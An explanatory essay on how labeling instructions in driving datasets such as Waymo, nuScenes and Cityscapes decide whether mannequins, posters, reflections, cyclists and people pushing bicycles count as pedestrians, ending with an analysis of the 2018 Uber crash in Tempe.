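# Annotation guidelines as hidden specifications of pedestrians and cyclists in driving data

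## How does a labeling instruction decide what a driving system sees?

Automated vehicles, and ordinary cars with features such as automatic emergency braking, detect the people around them with software that learns from examples. Engineers record camera images and other sensor data on public roads. People called annotators mark the pedestrians, bicycles and cars in those recordings, and a program, the detector, adjusts its internal settings until its output resembles the marks. Annotators follow labeling instructions, which are written rules, usually with example images, about what to mark and how. Many of the rules are routine, but others settle borderline cases, such as whether to draw a box around a mannequin outside a shop.

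### Sensor data and labels

A camera records color, edges and lighting, so its images make it fairly easy to identify an object but hard to judge its distance. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Each scan produces a sparse cloud of points with accurate positions but little of the detail that distinguishes a person from a post. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) gives lidar's typical range as 50 to 100 meters. The nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, with data from six cameras, five radars and one lidar.

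In an image, an annotator may draw a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the object, or a mask, which covers the object's exact pixels. In a lidar cloud, the box is a cuboid. For nuScenes, annotators labeled two frames from each second of recording and gave every object one of 23 classes and a cuboid with a position, width, length, height and heading. The list of classes with their definitions is the taxonomy. An attribute records something that can change while the class stays the same, such as whether a bicycle has a rider. Dataset Ninja's *nuImages*, a catalog page for the image-only companion to nuScenes, counts 8,075 cycles with a rider and 28,036 without.

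Finished labels become ground truth, meaning that engineers treat them as correct when they train a detector and when they score it. They do this by convention, whether or not anyone has checked what was really in the street.

An ignore region is an area or object where a detection counts neither for nor against the detector. Bicycle racks are one example in *nuScenes* (2020). According to its supplement, annotators did not mark the bicycles in a rack individually, the scoring code skips the racks, and the team deleted all lidar points inside them before training its baseline lidar detector. Scale's *Private Docs Introduction*, customer documentation from the annotation company Scale AI with a changelog that stops in 2021, describes a "No Label Zone", a single cuboid placed over a parking lot or over lanes beyond a solid barrier. The same page lists parking lots among the places where annotators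 do mark objects, so presumably the customer chooses. The zone becomes an ignore region only if the customer's training code treats it as one, and otherwise people walking through it count as background.

### Who writes the instructions and who applies them

An annotation vendor labels data according to instructions from its customer, typically a carmaker, a parts supplier or a developer of driving software. Scale's customers send the instructions with the data, as one field of the job request. In the sample request, that field contains a single sentence: "Please label all cars, pedestrians, and cyclists in each frame." Scale also has a standard set of class definitions, which it is willing to customize.

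*Annotation Instructions*, from the Swedish vendor Kognic, describes an instruction as a set of classes, the shape to draw for each, a set of properties, and a guideline document on how to draw the shapes. Project managers, developers and administrators with access to the project can write one. Kognic locks each version once it goes into production, so that a label can be traced to the version used to make it.

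Annotators do not always follow the customer's original text. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 people from companies and research institutes in Europe for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025). A perception expert at an annotation company said that the company often revises clients' guidelines, and complained that annotators should not have to read 140 pages. A machine-learning expert at a supplier said that annotators sometimes do not understand why they are labeling a thing. A university researcher described carmakers' requirements reaching annotators incomplete or altered. The researcher's account comes from outside the companies, and these interviews can establish that a problem occurs but not how often.

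Published datasets also have gaps. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective written partly by members of the original team, reports that Scale AI, which annotated nuScenes, did several rounds of quality checks that were undocumented. The nuScenes team then checked the size and class of every tracked object, and the position, orientation and attributes of every cuboid. It also rendered a video of each scene and found several missing annotations that way.

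Carmakers and vendors seldom publish the labeling instructions behind their products, so outsiders depend on a few public documents. Waymo, the robotaxi company, offers labeled sensor data for 2,030 driving segments in its Open Dataset. The labeling specification is a file in Waymo's code repository, cited in *Waymo Open Dataset*, the documentation for the dataset toolkit py123d. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) reprints the pedestrian rules in a supplement. The paper's main text has a shortened version that excludes dummies, covered objects and indoor pedestrians, none of which the reprinted list mentions. The reprint is the better guide, although its heading presents it as an example and it may be incomplete.

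The annotator instructions for nuScenes and nuImages are in the nuscenes-devkit repository. *nuscenes-devkit 1.2.0* (Caesar, Beijbom and colleagues, 2025) describes the kit as common to both datasets. Caesar and colleagues released the nuScenes instructions with the taxonomy and the scoring code, hoping for "industry-wide standardization".

Someone uploaded another document, a set of instructions for drawing 2D boxes dated October 2020, to a document-sharing site without naming an author or a company. Its attributes resemble those of nuImages, but no primary source has been found that confirms who wrote it, so it should not be used to support any important claim.

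The Waymo and nuScenes rules apply to research data. Waymo and other companies may use different rules to label data for the vehicles they put on the road.

### From the written sentence to the vehicle's plan

Waymo instructs annotators to leave mannequins, statues, billboards, posters and reflections of people unlabeled. If a recording vehicle drives past a mannequin that a clothing shop has stood on the sidewalk, the mannequin should get no label.

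An annotator who reaches that frame has to decide what the figure is. If the camera image does not settle whether something is a pedestrian, another Waymo rule applies, and the annotator again draws nothing. So a clear mannequin and a doubtful human being end up in the same way. (Annotators also make mistakes, and Vats and colleagues show masks in Waymo's data that break the written rules.)

The dataset then has no entry for a mannequin, and in the label file the spot looks the same as bare pavement. Someone reviewing the labels later cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

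When the annotator does draw a box, its label goes through the class mapping, a table that merges or drops a dataset's fine classes before training or scoring. The nuScenes detection benchmark reduces the dataset's 23 classes to 10. Adults, children, police officers and construction workers all become pedestrians, while wheelchairs and strollers, among others, are dropped. The merging is not trivial. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same circle of interviewees, mentions uncertainty over whether a construction worker is a pedestrian as a case of vague definition.

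Next comes training. Say the detector gives the mannequin a pedestrian probability *p* of 0.9. The training software compares this with a target *y*, which is 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for anything else, by computing a loss, a number that grows with the error. A common choice is cross-entropy:

L = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Anything annotators leave unlabeled has a target of 0 under the usual convention. The rules could treat the mannequin in any of the following ways.

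| Ruling on the mannequin | Target | Loss at *p* = 0.9 | Effect on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it unlabeled | 0 | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 | strong push down |
| Label it a pedestrian | 1 | −ln 0.9 = 0.105 | slight push up |
| Place it in an ignore region | none | 0 | no push |

The rows share the same image and detector and differ only in the ruling, yet the loss for the unlabeled mannequin is about 22 times the loss for the labeled one. How hard training pushes the detector's raw score up or down depends on the slope of the loss. The slope with respect to that score, which the detector converts into a probability with the logistic function, is *p* − *y*. This is 0.9 for the unlabeled mannequin and −0.1 for the labeled one, so training pushes the score down nine times as hard when the mannequin is unlabeled as it pushes the score up when the mannequin is labeled. Many detectors use variants of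 this loss, which generally change the sizes of the pushes but not their directions.

Lowering the score for an unlabeled mannequin weakens whatever cues led the detector to 0.9, perhaps an upright shape, clothes and a head, which living people also have. Labeled pedestrians elsewhere in the data strengthen those cues, so the detector comes to rely on whatever separates people from mannequins, if anything in the data does. If annotators label a share *q* of a set of indistinguishable figures as pedestrians and leave the rest unlabeled, and the detector gives each figure a score *p*, the average loss is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = *q*. So if one distant figure in ten is a mannequin, and the annotators somehow know which, the best score for all ten is 0.9. If the detector can tell mannequins from people, but annotators forget the mannequin rule three times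 in ten, the best score for a mannequin is 0.3.

Engineers score the trained detector on recordings left out of training. The nuScenes benchmark uses average precision. The scoring code ranks detections by confidence and counts one as correct if its center is within a set distance of the center of a labeled object of the same class, with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 meters. The more usual test, overlap between boxes, works badly for narrow objects such as pedestrians because a small error in position can leave no overlap. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labeled objects that the detector finds. Average precision is roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall.

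Under this scheme, detecting an unlabeled mannequin with a confidence of 0.9 is a false alarm, and it hurts the score more because it ranks high. If it ranks first, only half of the detections are correct by the time the detector finds its first real pedestrian. The same detection would count as a success if the annotators had labeled the mannequin a pedestrian, and it would not count at all in an ignore region. The score cannot reveal a bad rule, because the training and test labels come from the same instructions. A detector that reproduces a mistaken rule perfectly will get a perfect score.

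On the road, the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, typically receives a list of objects with their classes, positions, sizes, headings and speeds. If mannequins were left unlabeled in the training data, the detector will tend to leave a mannequin off this list, and the planner then has no pedestrian to slow down for. If they were labeled as pedestrians, the mannequin goes on the list and the vehicle may give way to a shop display. If they were marked as ignore regions, the deployed detector must still output something for the mannequin, because ignore regions exist only in training and scoring. It will probably report a person, since it had no training examples that distinguish mannequins from people. Other parts of the vehicle can reduce these effects. A mannequin reflects laser pulses like any other solid object, so a system that also looks for obstacles in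 general could still avoid it.

Since 2020 the nuScenes detection benchmark has included planning KL-divergence. As Fong and colleagues describe it, this measure compares what a planner would do given a detector's output with what it would do given the human labels, and a detector that causes no difference scores 0. The labels therefore set the standard for driving as well as for detection. If annotators have left a person out, the ideal plan on this measure takes no account of that person.

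### Hidden specifications

If an engineer proposed a requirement that a vehicle must not classify mannequins as pedestrians, colleagues would presumably ask how the vehicle would tell the difference, what would happen if it mistook a living person for a mannequin, and how anyone would test it. The labeling rule on mannequins pushes the detector toward much the same behavior, but it enters the project as advice to annotators about where to draw boxes. In their paper on requirements, Saeeda and colleagues make a similar distinction between ordinary software requirements, which define what a system does, and annotation requirements, which govern how people prepare the data it learns from.

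A hidden specification is a rule that determines what a system must recognize but that nobody has recorded or reviewed as a requirement on the system. The rule can be public. Anyone can read Waymo's mannequin rule, but it would still be a hidden specification if Waymo's safety engineers had never considered it as a requirement. The published rules don't show whether they did. A long and careful guideline can also be a hidden specification.

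*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a template for writing each annotation rule as a separate, unambiguous and verifiable requirement. The template has different patterns for common cases, rare or ambiguous cases, and conditions that call for an exception, such as a scene outside the vehicle's intended operating domain. Current practice appears to be mixed. Saeeda and colleagues report that carmakers and suppliers work with traceable, version-controlled guidelines, but they also quote a researcher at a supplier who describes the process of defining annotation requirements as mostly ad hoc.

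"Specification" may be too strong a word for labeling instructions, because a label only influences a detector, which may generalize in ways no annotator intended, and the detector is only one part of the vehicle. How much this objection matters depends on what the rules contain, how closely annotators follow them, and what detectors do as a result. How far do labeling instructions determine which people a driving system recognizes, and does anyone responsible for the system's safety review them for that effect?

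## Do mannequins, posters and reflections count as people?

City streets contain many human figures that are not people, such as shop mannequins, statues, models on bus-shelter advertisements and reflections of passers-by in windows. An annotator can leave such a figure unlabeled, label it as a person, label it with an attribute that records what it is, or put it in an ignore region. Driving datasets differ in which option they use, and the difference matters most when a real person looks like one of these figures.

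### The rules in each dataset

*InsightSeg* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2026) reprints Waymo's rule that likenesses of people get no label. The rule covers solid objects, printed pictures and reflections in one sentence and gives no reason for excluding any of them.

Leaving a likeness unlabeled can also be a vendor's default. *Mixed Signals* (2025) presents lidar recordings from three vehicles and a roadside unit, labeled by annotators at the vendor Segments.ai. Their instructions are a form with one column for the customer's answers and another for the vendor's defaults, which apply if the customer gives none. For reflections, both columns read "Do not label", so readers can't tell whether the research team considered the question. In lidar data, "reflections" probably means ghost points, which appear when a laser pulse bounces off glass or metal before reaching an object. The form is also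 inconsistent about unclear objects. Under its general rules, annotators leave them unlabeled, but under its cuboid rules, they assign them to an "unsure" category that is missing from the form's list of categories.

*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) marks posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as ignore regions. The dataset adds pedestrian boxes to Cityscapes, a collection of street images from Germany and neighboring countries in which annotators had already outlined the people. A tool showed the CityPersons annotators these outlines one at a time, but they had to search the whole image for likenesses. The team used the ignore regions in both training and scoring. *WiderPerson* (2019), a dataset of crowded scenes, treats likenesses the same way.

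The original Cityscapes definition of a person, which Vats and colleagues also reproduce, has no rule on likenesses of people. To separate walkers from riders, annotators imagine that the human moved one meter and stopped again, and they use the label "person" if the human would have walked. The word "human" presumably excludes statues, but the definition gives no guidance on how to label a convincing poster.

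EuroCity Persons, with images from 31 cities in 12 European countries, has a separate class for likenesses of people. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) give large posters and reflections in store windows as examples, but do not mention statues or mannequins.

There is little evidence that driving datasets use an attribute to mark such cases. Under the anonymous instructions from October 2020, annotators label mannequins as adults and mark clear reflections with an attribute. Dataset Ninja's table of nuImages attributes has no entry for reflections, so it doesn't support reading these instructions as the nuImages rule. If nuImages annotators did mark reflections, the marks were not included in the released data, and the table doesn't show how they labeled mannequins. A clearer example from outside driving is *Wake Vision* (2024), a dataset for person detection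 on very small devices. Its labelers used a single menu, which cost ten cents per image, to record whether an image contained a person and then whether it contained a depiction or a reflection. The second answer became metadata, so users of the data can decide for themselves whether to count depictions and reflections as people.

Ma, Ushiku and Sagara (2022) wrote opposite rules for people in mirrors and posters when they relabeled images from two collections of everyday photographs for *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets*. They had annotators label these figures in COCO images but exclude them in Open Images. They mention that they did not create the two guidelines together. Both guidelines exclude statues and dolls. The COCO version also excludes a "full-body costume", which would presumably leave a living person in a mascot suit unlabeled.

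| Rules | Mannequins and statues | Posters | Reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | no label | no label | no label |
| CityPersons, WiderPerson | ignore region | ignore region | ignore region |
| EuroCity Persons | not mentioned | separate class | separate class |
| Cityscapes | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Mixed Signals | not mentioned | not mentioned | no label |
| Ma and colleagues, for COCO | no label | person | person |
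| Ma and colleagues, for Open Images | no label | no label | no label |

People behind glass are real but may not matter to the vehicle. EuroCity annotators label and tag them, but the scoring code ignores them. The COCO rules from Ma and colleagues include people seen through glass. The Waymo list does not mention people inside buildings. None of these rules distinguishes a café customer from someone waiting behind the glass wall of a bus shelter, who could step into the road a second later.

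Annotators may make up a rule where none exists. The annotator in *Notes on image annotation* (2012), who worked on general photographs, never labeled anything behind a closed window. The same annotator once labeled the far end of a room, then noticed a reflected faucet and realized that the far end was a mirror. Street data contains similar mistakes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of datasets for road safety, shows reflections on car bodies, passengers behind bus windows and figures on posters all labeled "person-group-far-away".

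### Telling a likeness from a person

In a single image, a detector can use a poster's border, flat lighting, a missing shadow, a blank face or a shop-window setting as a cue that a figure is not a real person. Most of these cues fade with distance. In EuroCity images, a person 1.7 meters tall is 100 pixels high at 25 meters but only about 31 pixels high at 80 meters, where a blank face is hard to distinguish from a real one. Close-up detail can also mislead. In *InsightSeg*, printed people and bags on a poster led an automatic labeler to retrieve advice meant for real pedestrians with bags.

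Position is a better cue for some posters. Suppose a camera sits 1.4 meters above a flat road, and a poster shows a figure 0.85 meters tall whose feet are 1 meter off the ground, or 0.4 meters below the camera. If software places the feet on the road, 1.4 meters below the camera, it will overestimate both the figure's distance and its height by a factor of 1.4/0.4 = 3.5. The software can then reject the figure because a person wouldn't be about 3 meters tall, but this test won't rule out a life-size mannequin on the sidewalk.

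Lidar can show that a poster is flat, but a mannequin has the shape of a body. Even flatness is hard to detect at long range. At 50 meters, a lidar that measures every 0.2 degrees has points about 17 centimeters apart, so roughly three fall across a person's width.

A figure that walks is not a mannequin, but one that stands still may be a person waiting to cross. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which tracking objects over time removed up to 37% of false detections, but that result has little bearing on likenesses. The false detections that tracking removes tend to be chance alignments of objects at different depths, which stop looking like a person as the camera moves, whereas a poster or mannequin still looks like one from frame to frame.

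Reflections are a different problem because they move exactly as people do. Flat glass shows a pedestrian as far behind the surface as the real one is in front, so someone standing 3 meters from a shop window appears 3 meters inside the shop, at full height and with feet at street level. The position test therefore does not catch the error. If that person walks toward the road, the reflection walks away from it. A stereo pair of cameras, which measures distance by comparing two views, will give the same false position. Lidar often helps because most of a pulse passes through ordinary glass and hits no body inside the shop. A good mirror, though, reflects the pulse to the real person and back. The sensor calculates position as if the pulse had traveled in a straight line, so it places the points behind the mirror, where the image appears to the cameras.

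A reflection also means that a real person is nearby, perhaps one the cameras cannot see directly. A detector trained to treat reflections as background will discard that information, while one trained to label them as pedestrians will pass it on with the wrong position and direction. A separate class or attribute for reflections could in principle let the planner use the warning without relying on the location, an advantage it would not have for posters.

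### Measured errors

The EuroCity paper has the most useful measurements. Braun and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, to find pedestrians and then sorted its mistakes on the test images. They chose to count every detection of a poster or reflection as an error. Clothes, depictions and reflections were main causes of false detections. As they tightened the confidence threshold, from 6 false detections per image to 0.004, likenesses made up a growing share of those that remained, though they plot the share without giving a number. The detector therefore gave posters higher confidence scores than most of its other mistakes.

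The model had no likeness class during training, so posters presumably counted as background, much as they would under Waymo's rule. Evidently, this did not train it to reject them.

The team also damaged the training labels on purpose. They measured the log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine limits on false detections between 0.01 and 1 per image. More false detections raise this rate because the detector then needs a stricter threshold to stay within each limit. With intact labels, the rate was 9.4%.

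| Change to the training labels | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| Add false boxes on person-like background, 10% of the number of real pedestrians | 12.7% |
| Add false boxes at random places, 50% | 9.9% |
| Delete 10% of real boxes | 10.2% |
| Delete 25% of real boxes | 11.7% |

The person-like boxes were the 11,000 most confident mistakes of a partly trained detector. They did four times as much harm as deleting the same proportion of real people. Deletion raises the miss rate to 11.7%. Part of that rise comes from having fewer examples, since training on 75% of the data gives a miss rate of 10.0%. The other 1.7 points probably arise because training treats the unlabeled people as background.

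This seems to favor keeping likenesses out of the pedestrian class, but there are two reasons for caution. The added boxes contained whatever the early detector had mistaken for pedestrians, and nobody checked how many contained likenesses. Also, a test set that counted mannequins as people would not have penalized a detector for finding them.

The deletions were also random, whereas a bad rule on likenesses would remove a particular kind of person. A detector's failure to find that kind of person would barely change its average score over all pedestrians. If one pedestrian in a thousand wore a full-body costume, a detector that missed all of them would score at most 0.1 percentage points worse.

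Tests of ignore regions leave open whether posters belong in them, because the regions tested held crowds, tiny figures and doubtful cases, many of them real people. When Braun and colleagues treated these regions as background during training, the miss rate rose from 9.4% to 10.9%. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar effect, 1.33 points, on the older Caltech pedestrian dataset. These results show that it is harmful to teach a detector that real people are background.

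The EuroCity team also has not tested a separate class for likenesses, although they propose one. In their closest experiment, they trained the detector on riders as a second class and penalized it for confusing riders with pedestrians. Its miss rate for pedestrians fell from 11.0% to 10.3%. A separate class for posters may well have a similar effect, but a life-size photograph of a pedestrian is harder to distinguish from a real one than a rider on a bicycle is.

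All these figures describe single images. State-of-the-art detectors of the time found about 90% of pedestrians at 0.1 to 0.3 false detections per image. At the EuroCity camera's 20 frames per second, that is at least two false detections every second, yet production cars with such systems did not brake for all of them. Braun and colleagues attribute this to geometry, tracking, extra sensors and detectors' better performance on nearby objects. The number of needless stops therefore cannot be calculated from the number of false detections.

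### Excluding or including likenesses

The first reason to exclude mannequins is that they are not people. A car that brakes hard for an advertisement may be hit from behind, and its driver may well turn the driver assistance system off. Braun and colleagues consider a detection rate of about 90% acceptable for driver assistance only if there are essentially no false alarms.

The case for inclusion rests on the unequal cost of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a figure is a person, *M* the cost of failing to stop for a person, and *F* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when

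*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If *M* is a thousand times *F*, the vehicle should stop whenever the probability that the object is a person exceeds about 0.1%. On this view, labeling a mannequin as a person does little harm and protects anyone who resembles one. The threshold can be higher when an attentive driver can still brake, so a rule that suits driver assistance may be wrong for a driverless vehicle.

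Defenders of exclusion can reply that the planner should account for these consequences. Labels should be accurate, the detector should output an accurate probability, and the planner can then be as cautious as its designers like. I see no flaw in this division of labor, but it depends on *p* being right for unusual people, for whom the labels are least reliable. A street performer who poses as a silver statue looks like a statue in almost every frame. Under Waymo's rule on doubtful figures, an annotator who cannot tell draws no box, so the performer counts as background in the data.

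Benchmark scores are unlikely to reveal the problem. The CityPersons pedestrian benchmark ignores seated people, just as it ignores statues, and the EuroCity pedestrian benchmark ignores anyone tagged as sitting or lying down. Whether a detector finds a person lying motionless in the road therefore has no effect on its EuroCity pedestrian score.

Giving likenesses a separate class or attribute seems the best of the available treatments, mainly because it is reversible. Engineers can later map marked likenesses to background, pedestrians or ignore regions, but to find unlabeled ones they would have to search every image again. Marking likenesses takes annotators more work and creates more chances to mislabel a real person as a likeness. The labels also help only if someone trains on them, and the EuroCity team did not use its poster and reflection labels as a class in its baseline detectors.

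## When is a person with a bicycle or in a vehicle a pedestrian, a cyclist or part of the vehicle?

When a pedestrian gets on a bicycle, driving datasets usually change her class, and some stop giving her a label of her own. Annotators need rules for when to make this change and what to do with the bicycle before and after it. They need similar rules for a passenger getting out of a car. The choice of class affects motion prediction as well as detection, because prediction software often relies on different assumptions about the speeds and paths of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles.

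### Three designs for bicycles and their riders

Waymo draws one box around a bicycle and its rider and calls the pair a cyclist. Its dataset description, *Perception*, lists vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs as the objects with lidar boxes, so a bicycle on its own has no box class. KITTI, an older German dataset still in wide use among researchers, also has a cyclist class and no bicycle class.

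nuScenes and nuImages label a cyclist as a bicycle. Annotators include the rider and any passenger in the bicycle's box, so a parked bicycle and a moving cyclist share a class and differ only in the rider attribute. By Dataset Ninja's counts, nuImages has about 3.5 bicycles and motorcycles without a rider for every one with a rider, so a detector trained on the class without the attribute learns mostly from riderless examples.

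Cityscapes and BDD100K, a large collection of American driving video, label a cyclist as a rider and the bicycle as a separate object. Cityscapes defines riders by how they would move one meter, so the class also includes motorcyclists, people on horseback and drivers of cars without roofs. Software that uses such labels has to match each rider to a vehicle afterwards. If the detector finds the rider but misses the vehicle, the planner can't distinguish a cyclist from a motorcyclist.

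Waymo's dataset contains two of these designs. Besides boxes, it has segmentation labels, which assign a class to each lidar point or image pixel. These labels have separate classes for bicycles and bicyclists, and for motorcycles and motorcyclists. A bicycle leaning against a wall therefore has a segmentation class but no box. The class names don't specify whether the wheels of a ridden bicycle belong to the bicycle or to the bicyclist.

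### One crossing under three sets of rules

Suppose a woman rides along a street, gets off, pushes her bicycle across the road and rides away.

| Step | Waymo boxes | nuScenes | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rides | Cyclist: one box around woman and bicycle | Bicycle with rider: one box around both | Rider and bicycle: an outline for each |
| She gets off | Cyclist becomes pedestrian | A pedestrian track begins; the bicycle loses its rider attribute | Rider becomes person |
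| She pushes the bicycle | Pedestrian: box around the woman only; no box for the bicycle | Pedestrian and bicycle without rider: a box for each | Person and bicycle: an outline for each |
| She remounts | Pedestrian becomes cyclist | The pedestrian track ends; the bicycle has a rider again | Person becomes rider |

Under the Cityscapes definition, someone standing with both legs on the same side of a bicycle is a person, so a woman who waits at a red light astride her bicycle is still a rider. The Waymo pedestrian rules that Vats and colleagues reprint mention only a person "riding a bicycle", so annotators have to use their own judgment if she is astride but stationary, or scooting with one foot on a pedal.

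A tracker is a program that links detections of the same object from frame to frame, and datasets for training trackers give each object an identity number. In the nuScenes family, the bicycle keeps one number through the whole scene, while the woman has one only during her walk. Waymo's design labels the woman throughout, but her class has to change twice. An annotator could keep her number across each change or end one track and start another, and the pedestrian rules contain no instruction on this. In *Mixed Signals*, annotators reuse the number when an object returns to the scene or comes out from behind something, but neither case covers getting off a bicycle.

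Cityscapes labels single images, so it has no tracks. If its scheme were applied to video, the woman and the bicycle could each keep one identity throughout, and only the woman's class would change. This seems the cleanest arrangement for tracking, though it requires separating two objects that overlap heavily in most views.

How a change of class affects a motion predictor depends on how much of the object's past movement it has observed. In *nuScenes*, moving pedestrians average 1.3 meters per second and moving bicycles 4 meters per second, which over three seconds comes to 3.9 and 12 meters. A predictor with a few seconds of observed positions can largely disregard these averages, but one that has just started a new track can't, and the change of class may be what started the new track. If the predictor treats the woman pushing her bicycle as a cyclist, it may predict that she will travel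 12 meters along the lane when she is walking across it. It makes the opposite error if it still treats her as a pedestrian after she remounts.

According to py123d, the object types in Waymo's separate motion prediction dataset are vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and other. No type is specific to people pushing bicycles, so a predictor would have to infer from movement that a person is pushing one.

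The change in what the box contains can also make a stationary person appear to move. A box around a ridden bicycle is perhaps 1.8 meters long, and under Waymo's rules it shrinks to the woman alone when she gets off. If she is standing half a meter from the middle of the bicycle, the center of the box jumps half a meter. A tracker that compares positions a tenth of a second apart would compute a speed of 5 meters per second for her. Trackers smooth out such jumps, but this also delays their response to real changes in speed.

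*Mixed Signals* has a related conflict in its rules. Annotators include the rider in the bicycle's cuboid, but they also keep the cuboid of any vehicle or rigid object the same size for the whole sequence, and the dataset defines a bicycle as a vehicle. Once the rider gets off, the annotator has to either resize the cuboid or leave a meter of empty space above the saddle.

### Pushed objects, motorcycles and passengers

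Under Waymo's rules, a pedestrian's box includes small things the person carries, such as an umbrella or a handbag, but not a bicycle or shopping cart the person pushes. Neither has its own box class, so a detector trained on Waymo's boxes learns to treat both as background. If someone pushes a bicycle out from between two parked cars, the front wheel may be most of a meter ahead of them and enters the lane first. The vehicle would have to detect the wheel by some other means, such as a general check for obstacles.

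The nuScenes taxonomy has a class for objects that people push or pull, such as shopping carts, but a pushed bicycle is still labeled as a bicycle. Under the nuScenes instructions, the bicycle's box excludes a pedestrian standing next to it, and presumably also someone walking beside it. The Cityscapes person class is more explicit and includes people pushing bicycles. It also includes whatever the person carries, but not items that touch the ground.

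The default rule at Segments.ai, the vendor for *Mixed Signals*, is close to the reverse of Waymo's. Annotators exclude a person's trolley from the cuboid only if the taxonomy has a suitable class for it, so with a short class list the trolley becomes part of the person's cuboid. The research team's answer omits the trolley and has no rule for pushed bicycles. Pedestrians in this dataset are people "traveling on foot", which suggests that a person pushing a bicycle gets one cuboid and the bicycle gets another.

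*Mixed Signals* is also unclear about what counts as a bicycle. The published definitions group electric bikes with bicycles, whereas the annotators' form groups them with motorcycles. Mopeds are motorcycles in the definitions but share a class with Segways on the form. The benchmark has only three classes (vehicles, bikes and pedestrians), so some of these conflicts may disappear in scoring, but they would still affect anyone who trains on the original ten classes.

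nuScenes and Cityscapes label motorcyclists the same way they label cyclists. nuScenes includes the rider and any passenger in the motorcycle's box, while Cityscapes labels the rider and the motorcycle separately. Waymo's boxes have no motorcycle class, so a motorcyclist must be labeled as a vehicle, labeled as a cyclist or left unlabeled, and the pedestrian rules do not determine which. A predictor would forecast very different speeds for a motorcycle labeled as a vehicle and one labeled as a cyclist.

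A child on the back of a bicycle counts as a second rider in Cityscapes. In nuScenes, the child may make the box slightly larger but is not otherwise recorded, because the attribute records whether there is a rider, not how many people are aboard. Waymo's pedestrian rules put a small child in the same box as the adult holding them, but do not mention bicycle seats. One box is probably enough for steering around the bicycle, but not for counting how many people a detector missed.

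Some definitions are too loose to settle any of these cases. A class list from the annotation vendor Appen defines a rider as someone "riding something, especially a car" and a pedestrian as a person walking along a road or in a developed area. Taken literally, these definitions mean that every car passenger is a rider and that a woman who has stopped beside her bicycle is not a pedestrian.

### The crash in Tempe

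On the night of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Highway Accident Report* shows second by second how the software classified the woman.

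The software could class an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from a goal typical of the class, such as following the lane, and from the positions where it had previously detected the object. When the class changed, it discarded those earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
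|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along that lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

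The first class came from radar and the rest from lidar. The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer could. It then held back braking for one second. ATG had built in this delay because it worried about violent maneuvers after false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

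Her movement was fairly easy to predict. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left of two through lanes, each 13.6 feet wide, and the SUV was in the right one. She had to cover roughly 20 feet (6 meters) to reach the point of impact, which required a speed of about 1.6 meters per second, a brisk walk. A program that extended her path at that speed would have put her in the SUV's lane more than a second before the SUV arrived. But the software discarded the positions needed for that calculation each time it changed her class, and then predicted the wrong direction because it assigned her the goal of following the lane.

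The prediction at 2.5 seconds was especially harmful because the SUV could still just have stopped within ATG's own limits, had the software correctly predicted a crossing and braked without delay. The SUV was then about 46 meters from the point of impact. ATG limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared, and its increase to 5 meters per second squared each second. From 20 meters per second, the SUV would have covered about 26 meters while the braking built up and another 16 before it stopped.

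NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an investigator's factual account, also says that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a person's path from their observed speed, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. ATG's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

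How wrong the classification "bicycle" was depends on the labeling rules. Under nuScenes rules, there was a bicycle without a rider in the road, and the software's error was missing the pedestrian beside it. Under Waymo's rules, the only correct box was a pedestrian. The NTSB calls the class both "bicyclist" and "bicycle" and does not describe what ATG's annotators were told to include in it.

The NTSB does not mention labeling instructions in its findings, statement of probable cause or recommendations. It names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include ATG's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The closest finding is that ATG had not adequately managed the risk of a system that could not correctly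 classify her or predict her path. The NTSB's only explanation for the misclassification is that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

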